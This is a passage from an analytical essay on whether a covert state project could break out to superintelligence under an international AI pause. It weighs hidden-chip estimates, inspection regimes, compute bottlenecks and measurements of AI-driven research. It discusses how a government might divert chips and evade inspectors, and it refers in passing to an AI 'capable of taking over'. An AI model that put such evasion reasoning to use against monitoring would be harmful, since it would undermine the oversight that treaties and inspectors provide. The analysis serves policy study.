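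The draft therefore restricts work on training methods that would bring general-purpose AI much closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to train. It also restricts ways of training across scattered small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis stays legal. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcement would be less practical if AI models could do the research.

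Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development, because such a system might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware. If one already existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections.

Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time largely in terms of chips. They consider the objection that a country could break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly because the treaty leaves existing chips intact. If states scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues keep the chips anyway, because people benefit from existing AI services and because they trust verification and enforcement to stop a violator in time. They note that destroying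 chips would lengthen breakout time only if algorithms did not improve. They do not forecast in this discussion that a small hidden cluster would take the lead within months.

### What the view has to assume

For a small violation to become a decisive lead within months, the loop has to speed up, which means r has to stay above 1 on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson put the chance of this at 30% to 60%. That is about the best estimate available, but it applies to a leading project with plenty of chips. In the main example of the worked model, though, r made little difference in the first two years.

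The covert model also has to be good at research from the beginning. If the agreement comes into force before any such model exists, the violator has to build one with human researchers, and the loop cannot start until they succeed. The view is much more plausible if the violator already has a model that can do most of the research when the agreement comes into force.

It also needs enough compute. Davidson himself told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to a software intelligence explosion and might stop one fairly early. The next table uses the worked model to show how long each project would take to reach a 1,000-fold gain, ignoring any shortage of chips for experiments. The other assumptions are also favorable: r is 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, and a leading project would start out doubling its software efficiency every month.

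| Compute share | Much duplicated effort (λ = 0.3) | Little duplicated effort (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1% | 2.1 years | 16 years |

A project with 1% of the compute does not break out within months in either column. Even with much duplicated effort, it would have to start about twice as fast as the table assumes to finish within a year.

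The view is more plausible if the violation is larger. The largest hidden facility that *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out has 100,000 H100e, or 10% of the compute of a rival with a million. On these assumptions, a facility of that size would reach a 1,000-fold gain in one to two years.

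## The view that a covert project would need many years because it lacks chips

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* predicts that automated research will rapidly speed itself up if nobody intervenes. However, it estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach the same point, almost entirely because it would have too few chips.

*Plan A* is an AI Futures Project scenario, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, restart AI research under joint rules in 2030 and hold back superintelligence until 2040. In the project's baseline without a deal, companies fully automate AI research in 2030. The project presents the deal as a recommendation and only its effects as forecasts. One of the scenario's supplements covers covert projects. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a close reading from a Japanese AI consultancy, credits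 Brendan Halstead with leading that part of the modeling.

The team's estimate of breakout time depends on its estimates of how many chips a government could hide, how much a shortage of chips slows research, and how likely inspectors are to find the project.

### How many chips could disappear

In the supplement's scenario, China starts a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the effort would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the chips later.

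Detection time ends only when detection is "unambiguous," so it would continue even if American intelligence noticed that shipments had gone missing but could not prove a covert project existed.

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25%, which is inside the team's interval but only a third of its median. Scott Alexander, who helped write the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027* and parts of this one, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden.

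| Figure | What it describes | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world AI compute | What a competent diversion effort could hide (200,000 to 2.8 million H100e out of 200 million) | Estimate, 80% interval |
| 1.5 million H100e | The median for the same effort, before later detection | Estimate |
| 1.5% of world AI compute | The share that inspectors fail to trace, in Astral Codex Ten | Alexander's summary of the team's estimate |
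| About 1% of world AI compute | The most that either side could still be hiding after a year of inspections | Event in the scenario |
| 500,000 H100e | The covert project in the branch where China cheats | Scenario assumption |
| 200 million H100e | The world total at the start of 2029 | Scenario assumption |

Smuggling gives a rough check on whether amounts like these are realistic. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Smugglers have therefore probably already moved more than the covert project's whole stock. But they only had to evade American export controls. Under the deal, the Chinese government would also have to hide the chips from foreign inspectors for years afterwards, with its own records open.

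Money would not be much of an obstacle. At the scenario's prices, 10,000 H100e cost about $100 million, so 500,000 would cost about $5 billion.

### How inspectors would trace the rest

A few companies design nearly all AI chips and a few factories make them, so the inventory can start with the sellers. In the first year of the deal, chip factories, suppliers and the owners of large data centers publish their big purchases and sales. Each chip should then appear in both the seller's and the buyer's records, so a buyer who leaves one out would be relying on the seller to leave it out too.

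Declarations begin with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e. Within a year, they cover every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, which Hamamoto gives as about 2,800 H100e. A state would need about 180 front companies to hold 500,000 H100e while keeping each company below that limit, and the sellers' records would still show the sales.

About 1% of sales in the scenario cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had scrapped old chips. Half of the missing chips turn up in data centers that analysts identify from satellite images. For the remaining half a percent, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

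Half a percent of 200 million H100e is one million, twice what the covert project has. Most owners of the missing chips may be innocent, but that helps a cheat pass off a hidden cluster as scrapped chips or somebody else's smuggling. The amnesty makes this harder, because each small smuggler who comes forward leaves fewer innocent explanations for the chips still missing.

The inventory then has to stay accurate. Auditors in the factories check that new chips go only to licensed data centers, and owners move their existing chips there too. Both sides pause new training runs at first. Existing models keep serving users on chips that inspectors have fitted with devices to verify that the chips aren't being used for training.

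This scenario is fictional, so it describes what the team thinks two motivated governments could do. The weakest point is probably the year before the deal, when a government that expects to sign can arrange false paperwork that inspectors will later rely on.

### From chips to years

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In the worked model, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.78, which is fairly close to the case in which researchers duplicate little of each other's work. However, this λ also includes the effect of having fewer chips for experiments.

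The team expects a covert project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal, even if the cheat prepared well. If the same rule holds over this wider gap, the project would do research about 14 times slower than those labs. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimates that an unrestrained race would take about a year to go from the automated coder to an AI capable of taking over. At the covert project's pace, that would take about 14 years, which fits Alexander's "somewhere north of a decade". This calculation is a reconstruction from the published figures, and the team's own model is more elaborate.

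The next table shows how many years a covert project would need to match one year of progress at a leading lab, for the middle and both ends of the team's interval.

| Compute compared with the leader | 3.5 times slower per tenfold cut | 6 times slower per tenfold cut | 8 times slower per tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 30 times less | 6.4 years | 14 years | 22 years |
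| 100 times less | 12 years | 36 years | 64 years |

With 30 times less compute, a covert project would take an estimated 6 to 22 years. At the fast end, a project that began in 2029 with everything the leading labs had would finish around 2035, well before the plan is due to finish in 2040. The plan would then depend on inspectors finding the project. A later deal would make the problem worse, because the models available to copy would be better.

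The number of hidden chips matters about as much as the slowdown. The team's median estimate for diversion is three times what the covert project has in the branch. The top two rows of the table also differ threefold in compute, and in the middle column they are eight years apart.

According to the AI Futures Project, most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The team also lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if researchers could not run very large experiments. If small experiments teach researchers most of what they need to know, having 30 times fewer chips would slow a covert project less than the estimate implies.

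One reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to finish work that the leading labs were a year from finishing when the pause began. The team attributed the delay to a lack of chips. About half of the world's 200 million H100e were going to AI research in early 2029, so a covert project with 500,000 H100e has half a percent of the world's research compute.

That answer settles the matter only if progress depends on compute as strongly as the team thinks. If λ is 0.3, as in the worked model's main example, a project with 30 times less compute would be slower by a factor of less than three, and the 14 years would become less than three years. Optimists and pessimists about covert projects could therefore agree about r, the condition for an intelligence explosion, and still disagree by a decade about breakout time.

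These times also run from the deal. The diversion starts a year earlier, so breakout time is a year longer.

### The chance of staying hidden

A slow project also has to hide for longer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors and spies have a constant 10% chance of finding it each year. A project that needs 6 years would then escape detection 53% of the time, and one that needs 14 years only 23% of the time. If the yearly chance is 20%, the figures are 26% and 4%. Keeping a covert project's share of compute small therefore adds more safety than the delay alone would.

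The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. It thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by then, so it worries less about cheating than about the deal breaking down.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of detection is too simple, because the chance can fall or rise over time. A cluster that survives its first three years is probably one of the better-hidden ones, so the odds of finding it in the fourth year are lower than they were in the first. But people quit, fall out with their superiors or defect, and detection methods may improve. The AI Futures Project puts a lot of hope in two technologies that it calls silver bullets. One is privacy-preserving AI auditing, in which an AI could search secret records and report only whether it had found a violation. The other is a reliable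 lie detector, which would let each side question the other's officials. In the scenario, such tools have made both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

Neither tool works reliably enough for this today, and the team accepts that lie detectors have downsides. It wants developers to build them in the open so that no single government can capture the technology. Even without the tools, the team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but it is less sure.

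Some critics are less worried than the team. One argues that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to cheat. Even if one did cheat, the critic puts the chance that espionage would expose the hidden project at better than 70%, after which the other side would probably bomb it. Another commenter replied that fear does not remove the temptation, because each side would still gain an advantage from having a somewhat more powerful AI than the agreement allows, and that if both thought AI was more dangerous, they would set a lower cap and have the same reason to exceed it.

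### A small share of a very large number

That quarter of one percent, 500,000 H100e, would have been an enormous computer a few years ago. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers never get the full speed out of a large cluster, but if the project gets 40% of it, the cluster performs about 2 × 10^20 operations a second.

| Training run | Time on 500,000 H100e at 40% utilization |
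|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the ban in MIRI's draft treaty | Under an hour and a half |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's | 1.2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times GPT-4's | 29 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 19 months |

The covert project could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about a day and finish a run about 25 times larger in a month. An agreement that relied on hidden projects being too small for dangerous training runs would fail against a project of this size unless runs only became dangerous at around 10^28 FLOP, and nobody knows the threshold.

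The project could also run many copies of the model it had trained. Eth and Davidson's figures imply that 10,000 H100s could run roughly 100,000 copies of a large early-2025 model. At that rate, 500,000 H100s could run about five million.

The case for a long breakout time therefore depends far more on limits to research than on limits to training runs. If each large run takes the whole cluster for a month, a covert project can do twelve a year, but only if it does nothing else. Its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs must all share the same 500,000 chips. A leading lab with 30 times as many can test a new method at a scale that would fill the covert cluster and still have 97% of its chips free. If a method that looked good in small tests fails at full size, the failed run has used a few percent of the lab's capacity for a month, but all of the covert project's.

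This argument is reasonable but weaker for a cheat who needs less than superintelligence. If one large training run using existing methods would be enough to produce a dangerous military or hacking tool, the relevant time is weeks (see the table above).

### Why the plan adds chips and holds back algorithms

Inspectors can do much more to limit a covert project's chips than its methods. The plan doesn't try to keep methods secret, because another of its principles is total research transparency, under which nearly all AI research becomes public. The team therefore wants most of the improvement in legally developed AI after 2030 to come from larger training runs on monitored chips, with regulators holding back new algorithms.

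According to Hamamoto, world compute in the scenario grows to 60 billion H100e by 2034, 300 times the total at the start of 2029. The covert project gains nothing from the chips the legal projects add. If the legal projects had instead kept the same chips and found methods 300 times as efficient, they would have gained about as much, assuming efficiency and chips are interchangeable. But once those methods were public, the covert project's 500,000 H100e would do the work of 150 million, three-quarters of the world's total at the start of 2029.

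Chips are also easier to take back, because governments can switch off a data center but can't recall a published algorithm.

The AI Futures Project would like developers to concentrate on methods that do not spread so easily. Large collections of training tasks are hard to copy, as are methods tailored to particular hardware. Other methods work well only at large scale, so a hidden project could read about them and gain little. The group lists as an open problem how to reward this research over the kind that helps everyone.

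The scenario illustrates the difficulty with an episode in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning. A model with this ability keeps learning from its work after release. The whole field hears about the results at once because research is public. American regulators want a ban, partly because the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, threaten each other and eventually agree to a ban.

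Researchers in a covert project would also have read the early results of research that was later banned, and they would ignore the ban. They would also know that the people best placed to judge had found the idea powerful enough to prohibit. Transparency makes it much harder for legal companies to cheat, but it also shows covert projects which research directions are most promising.

The ban also depends on the two leaders reaching an agreement every time. One critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario objects that it has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit and that governments would hesitate to sign a deal without one. A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that transparency plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. Even if that is right, the estimate of more than a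 decade assumes that the bargaining mostly succeeds. Each time it fails, a new method goes into general use, and the covert project speeds up without having to develop the method itself.

The opposite design to *Plan A* would limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. Tom Davidson criticizes *Plan A*'s growing stock of monitored chips as "dry tinder" that a collapse of the deal could set alight, and the AI Futures Project grants that limiting compute would be easier to enforce. But a hidden cluster would matter more under that design. The team has considered a case in which governments shut down AI development and dismantle the chip industry while a covert project continues with 100,000 chips. With no legal AI to compete with, algorithms ten or a hundred times better might bring the project within a few years of automating AI research. The same cluster would give it little advantage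 under *Plan A*, where the legal models are far ahead. The team does not think either design is clearly better.

### Could a hidden project rediscover the methods?

Holding back algorithms in the open does not stop a covert project from finding them itself, as a reader pointed out to the AI Futures Project. The reader estimated that running a human brain takes about a petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations per second) and that an H100e supplies at least that much. A covert project with 1.5 million H100e could then run more than a million simulated brains. It could raise one at 100 times normal speed, completing 25 years of life in three months, and then train 10,000 copies in different specialties.

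The team replied that the chip count supports the opposite conclusion. The plan limits algorithms and expands compute because algorithms reach covert projects but compute doesn't. The reader then asked what would stop the project from recreating the methods that everyone else had agreed not to develop.

The reply covers only why a hidden project would fall behind if progress came from chips, and the question is about progress from other sources. The slowdown estimate is a better answer. A hidden project that wants a forbidden method has to do the research on its own chips, at perhaps a fourteenth of the speed of a leading lab, and the estimate of more than a decade already allows for that. Rediscovery is therefore a separate problem only if the method is a shortcut, meaning that a small project could find it with few experiments and then use it with few chips.

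The disagreement seems to be mainly about how likely such a shortcut is. The team thinks that big jumps in architecture that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and the team would worry more if someone could show that much more effort would go into the search under *Plan A* than before. The plan tries to limit that effort by requiring publicly released AIs to be bad at AI research and having governments monitor how people use other AIs.

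The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when humans did the searching. A covert project with millions of AI researchers thinking about unusual designs for ten years would be a different kind of search, even if it had few chips to test the results. By the reader's arithmetic, raising one brain at 100 times normal speed would take only about 100 H100e, so a shortage of chips would not hold the project back in that case, but nobody has a method for doing this.

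A covert project might also gain from legal AI without doing the research. It could steal a legal model's weights or train its own model on a legal model's answers, a technique called distillation. The scenario assumes that governments eventually agree on whether they can prevent theft. The AI Futures Project says the plan partly depends on this, and it is still looking for better ways to limit what a cheat could gain through distillation.

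The published estimate is a best guess, and the team remains substantially uncertain about it. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. The analysis is new, and they think more work could improve it a good deal.

### Chips wear out

The estimate may also be too pessimistic. One critic points out that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. Owners of legal data centers can buy new ones, but a covert project can't if every chip factory has auditors and every new chip goes to a licensed site. It could try to build a secret factory, but the most advanced chips require lithography machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes.

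Chip failures could matter a great deal over a decade. If half of the hidden chips fail every five years, a milder assumption than the critic's, and research slows according to the team's sixfold rule, the project would never complete more than about nine years' worth of work at its original speed. It would therefore never achieve a breakout that needs 14 years of work on the full cluster.

The five-year figure is a commenter's guess, and a careful project could do better. It could run its chips cooler, strip dead servers for parts, and keep some chips switched off as spares, although holding back half of them would slow research by about 40% under the same rule. More smuggling would also help if the auditors missed any of the new chips. Even with the losses, a project could still finish in the quicker cases in the team's range. One that needs six years of work at full strength would take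 a little under ten.

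## The view that automated research will compound weakly for anyone

The AI Futures Project expects a shortage of chips to hold back a small covert project while the leading labs advance quickly. Some economists think the shortage could hold back the leaders too, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips.

Suppose a hidden cluster has 10,000 H100s, and testing one idea properly takes 100 of them for a week. The cluster can then test 100 ideas a week. If one idea in 20 works, the project makes five improvements a week, and a few dozen good researchers could supply all the ideas it can test. A million AI researchers would supply far more ideas, but the cluster would still run 100 tests a week. They could help by choosing better ideas to test. If every test succeeded, the project would make 100 improvements a week, 20 times as many as before. Adding another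 million researchers would then achieve nothing unless they found a way to make the tests use less compute.

### How well ideas can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a lab minimizing its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the elasticity is the percentage by which that ratio rises. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labor can make up for fixed compute. Below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps progress.

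In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates these ceilings with a standard formula that gives labor and compute equal weight. The table uses the same formula to show how many times faster research would go if the number of AI researchers grew and the chips stayed the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
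|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they argue, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also give two more direct reasons to think that experiments matter. Among the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. Researchers have also already automated much of their programming, first with code libraries and then with AI tools, but science has not sped up dramatically.

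Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is poor and that AI research might have an elasticity of 1 or more. They still think an explosion on fixed chips is unlikely by default.

### What four labs' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, pay, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. A lab that shifts further toward the cheaper input can presumably do without the other more easily.

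In the simplest estimate, the labs' compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% that pay rose relative to the price of compute. This is an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that a lab could replace compute with labor fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, since a test may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. The labs' models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so by this measure experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as firms do when they can't replace one input with another. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

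If the elasticity is above 1, the feedback loop accelerates when r is above 1, as in the worked model. If it is below 1, the loop accelerates on fixed chips only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

The second estimate is hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, which may partly explain their finding that labs can't do without them. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed much. Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments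 used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%.

The first estimate isn't secure either, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold that determines whether a ceiling exists. Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive.

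### Epoch AI's later estimates

Whitfill returned to the question with Epoch AI's Anson Ho in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). They considered an intermediate case in which the elasticity is exactly 1. Compute then imposes no ceiling, but extra AI researchers can increase only the part of the research effort that comes from labor. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute and a third to labor, so they divided their estimates of r by three. All of their central estimates then fall below 1. Their growth figures for OpenAI, for example, imply an r of about 0.95 before the division and about 0.3 after it.

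Ho later identified a different bottleneck, in training itself. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which he wrote for Epoch AI in 2026, discusses a study comparing the transformer with an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less for one of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to runs of 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data.

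If this is typical, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries comes from using a few good methods in ever larger training runs. A project that could not make its runs larger would stop getting those gains, however many researchers it had. But Ho points out that the study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data, which might not need larger runs, may explain a large part of recent progress. And he thinks software has been improving by about ten times a year, much faster than most models of an explosion assume. That makes an explosion more likely, though on balance he leans against one.

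### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson's main reply is that a lab can run more experiments even with a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. In the example of the hidden cluster, if each test needed 10 chips instead of 100, the project could test 1,000 ideas a week.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that these grow as fast as the models do. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument, but it is weaker if Ho is right about training, because some of that progress would then have come from the larger runs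 themselves.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can rely on small experiments only to a limited extent. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but stop working at large scale.

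Automated researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early and make the code run faster. Factory data are weak evidence about this, because they measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would go six times as fast if all of a lab's staff were as good as its best employee. He also thinks that a lab needs only one good way around the bottleneck, such as smaller experiments, better data or better tools for existing models.

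Davidson tests the factory estimates by applying them to an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At an elasticity of about 0.7, these researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. He finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong version of his note, added that the ratio of labor to compute in AI has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed, but he thought the point was weaker against a model that counts near-frontier experiments.

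He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would make little difference until AI had increased the total research labor about 100,000-fold. His estimate is a judgment based partly on conversations with researchers, and nobody has measured the elasticity.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, even with compute bottlenecks. Ho, who leans toward strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of roughly the same event at about 15%.

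### Limits that chips do not explain

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out both experiments and training compute, yet an intelligence explosion occurs in only 49% of its simulations. In this model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task and also need less computing per task. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold up the rest, and if only its capability improves, the project has to spread the same computing over more tasks. The limit is usually how fast efficiency improves. A shortage of experiments would presumably lower the 49% figure.

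Experiments also take time, and many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and try again. The usual growth equation has no such limit, and neither does the worked model. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can usefully absorb at once. Better technology, such as systems for coordinating teams of AI agents, can raise this ceiling. The usual results hold if the ceiling rises as fast as the research effort, but if it rises more slowly, an explosion may come later or not at all.

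A limit of this kind has the opposite effect on an agreement from a shortage of chips. Like duplicated effort in the worked model, it slows a leading lab more than a covert project, which may be too small to reach the limit. Anyone who expects weak compounding therefore needs to say why, because the covert project is much worse off if the reason is a shortage of compute.

### Why new data may not settle it

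In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress toward very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier.

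Much of the disagreement was about how research works, and participants often talked past each other. On one account, AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times more productive. Bottlenecks appear, but faster research soon removes them. Alternatively, AI might take over just as much of the work, but each round of research might yield too little to drive the next, so progress fizzles out. Others expect AI to master tasks such as coding but not to devise whole research programs or operate data centers, so the tasks it can't do would limit the pace of progress. On the "expanding pie" account, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress might then be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

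Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because optimists and skeptics can each explain away evidence that seems to count against them. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic could see a limit in their general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more research tasks, an optimist sees the feedback loop getting stronger. A skeptic may think those tasks were the easy ones to specify and check, so fast progress on them only brings the next bottleneck closer.

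In the table of elasticities, ten times the research labor makes research 2.4 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.7 and 3.2 times as fast if it is 1. These speed-ups would be hard to tell apart with measurements inside a company. With a million times the labor, the speed-ups are 5 and 1,000, but by then it would be too late to design an agreement around the measured elasticity.

Ho and Whitfill would like researchers to test the question with experiments, for example by giving AI researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. They concede that testing ideas at the scale of the largest models would require training a model that large. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what experiments could show in the next year or two. It argues that today's models probably can't do all of the research, so any experiment would show diminishing returns,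 even if a later model that could do all of it would not.

Participants at the workshop nevertheless broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now.

### What a compute bottleneck would mean for an agreement

A covert project would have plenty of AI researchers but few chips for experiments, so it would be especially vulnerable to a bottleneck in experiments. How much it would lose depends on how the growth equation represents the need for experiments. The next table shows the software gain under three assumptions for the worked model's main example, a project with 1% of a leading project's compute. The leading project starts at the same speed in all three.

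| Years undetected | Experiments ignored | Experiments are two-thirds of research effort | Fewer experiments slow a small project further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 2.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 6.7 times | 4.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 98 times | 21 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 9,300 times | 85 times | 1.7 times |

The third column applies Ho and Whitfill's correction, which cuts r from 2 to 2/3. The loop no longer accelerates, and a 1,000-fold gain takes the covert project about ten years instead of 5.2. But the project's lead after two years is only slightly smaller, because the loop adds little in that time.

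In the last column, r is still 2, so a leading project would still have an explosion, but experiment compute has its own exponent of 0.5, in line with METR's guesses. The covert project then starts 40 times slower than the leader instead of four times slower, and after six years it has not doubled its efficiency. This kind of bottleneck could make a small covert project harmless without stopping an explosion at a large one.

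In that case, hidden chips are the right thing to count, because a project with 100 times fewer chips is 40 times slower. A tenfold cut in chips slows it about sixfold, matching the AI Futures Project's estimate. Finding half of a project's hidden chips would slow it by 43%, compared with 19% in the main example. If the project had 10% of the leader's compute instead of 1%, its gain after six years would be about 70-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Toner and colleagues expect highly automated research to make compute advantages between countries matter more, since whoever has the most chips can run the most AI researchers.

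Breakout may take longer still if the forbidden capability lies outside AI research. Some workshop participants doubted that an AI good at improving AI would quickly become good in fields such as materials science or manufacturing, because it might need large amounts of data or slow trial and error in each one. A covert project without customers would have fewer ways to collect that data.

A hidden project could still make progress if compounding is weak. Suppose AI can make research at most five times as fast, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.7, and the project has 10% of a leading lab's chips, which makes it about six times slower. It would then work at five-sixths of the speed the leading lab had before AI did any research. If that lab was tripling its software efficiency every year, the project would improve its own about 2.5-fold a year and nearly 40-fold in four years. If an agreement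 had stopped everyone else's research, that whole improvement would be a lead over them.

The training bottleneck that Ho describes could even help a violator at first. If the best methods give larger gains in larger runs, a low cap on training keeps every compliant developer from getting the full benefit of methods they already know. A project that breaks the cap could get that benefit in a single large run, without any automated research.

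## What measurements of AI-driven research show so far

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all of the research. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers began to publish measurements of AI systems doing research. The latest, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AP (2026) reported its main result on November 5, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

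Progress could speed up once, when researchers get a useful new tool, and then continue at the new pace, so a doubling of the pace does not prove that automated research compounds.

### How much of the work Claude does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without humans. Levels 3 and 4 matter most at present. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

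Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and it did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

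The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude changed. Nearly two-thirds of the work is at level 3, one level below the cutoff, so a modest improvement in the model or a slightly more generous grader can move many tasks past it.

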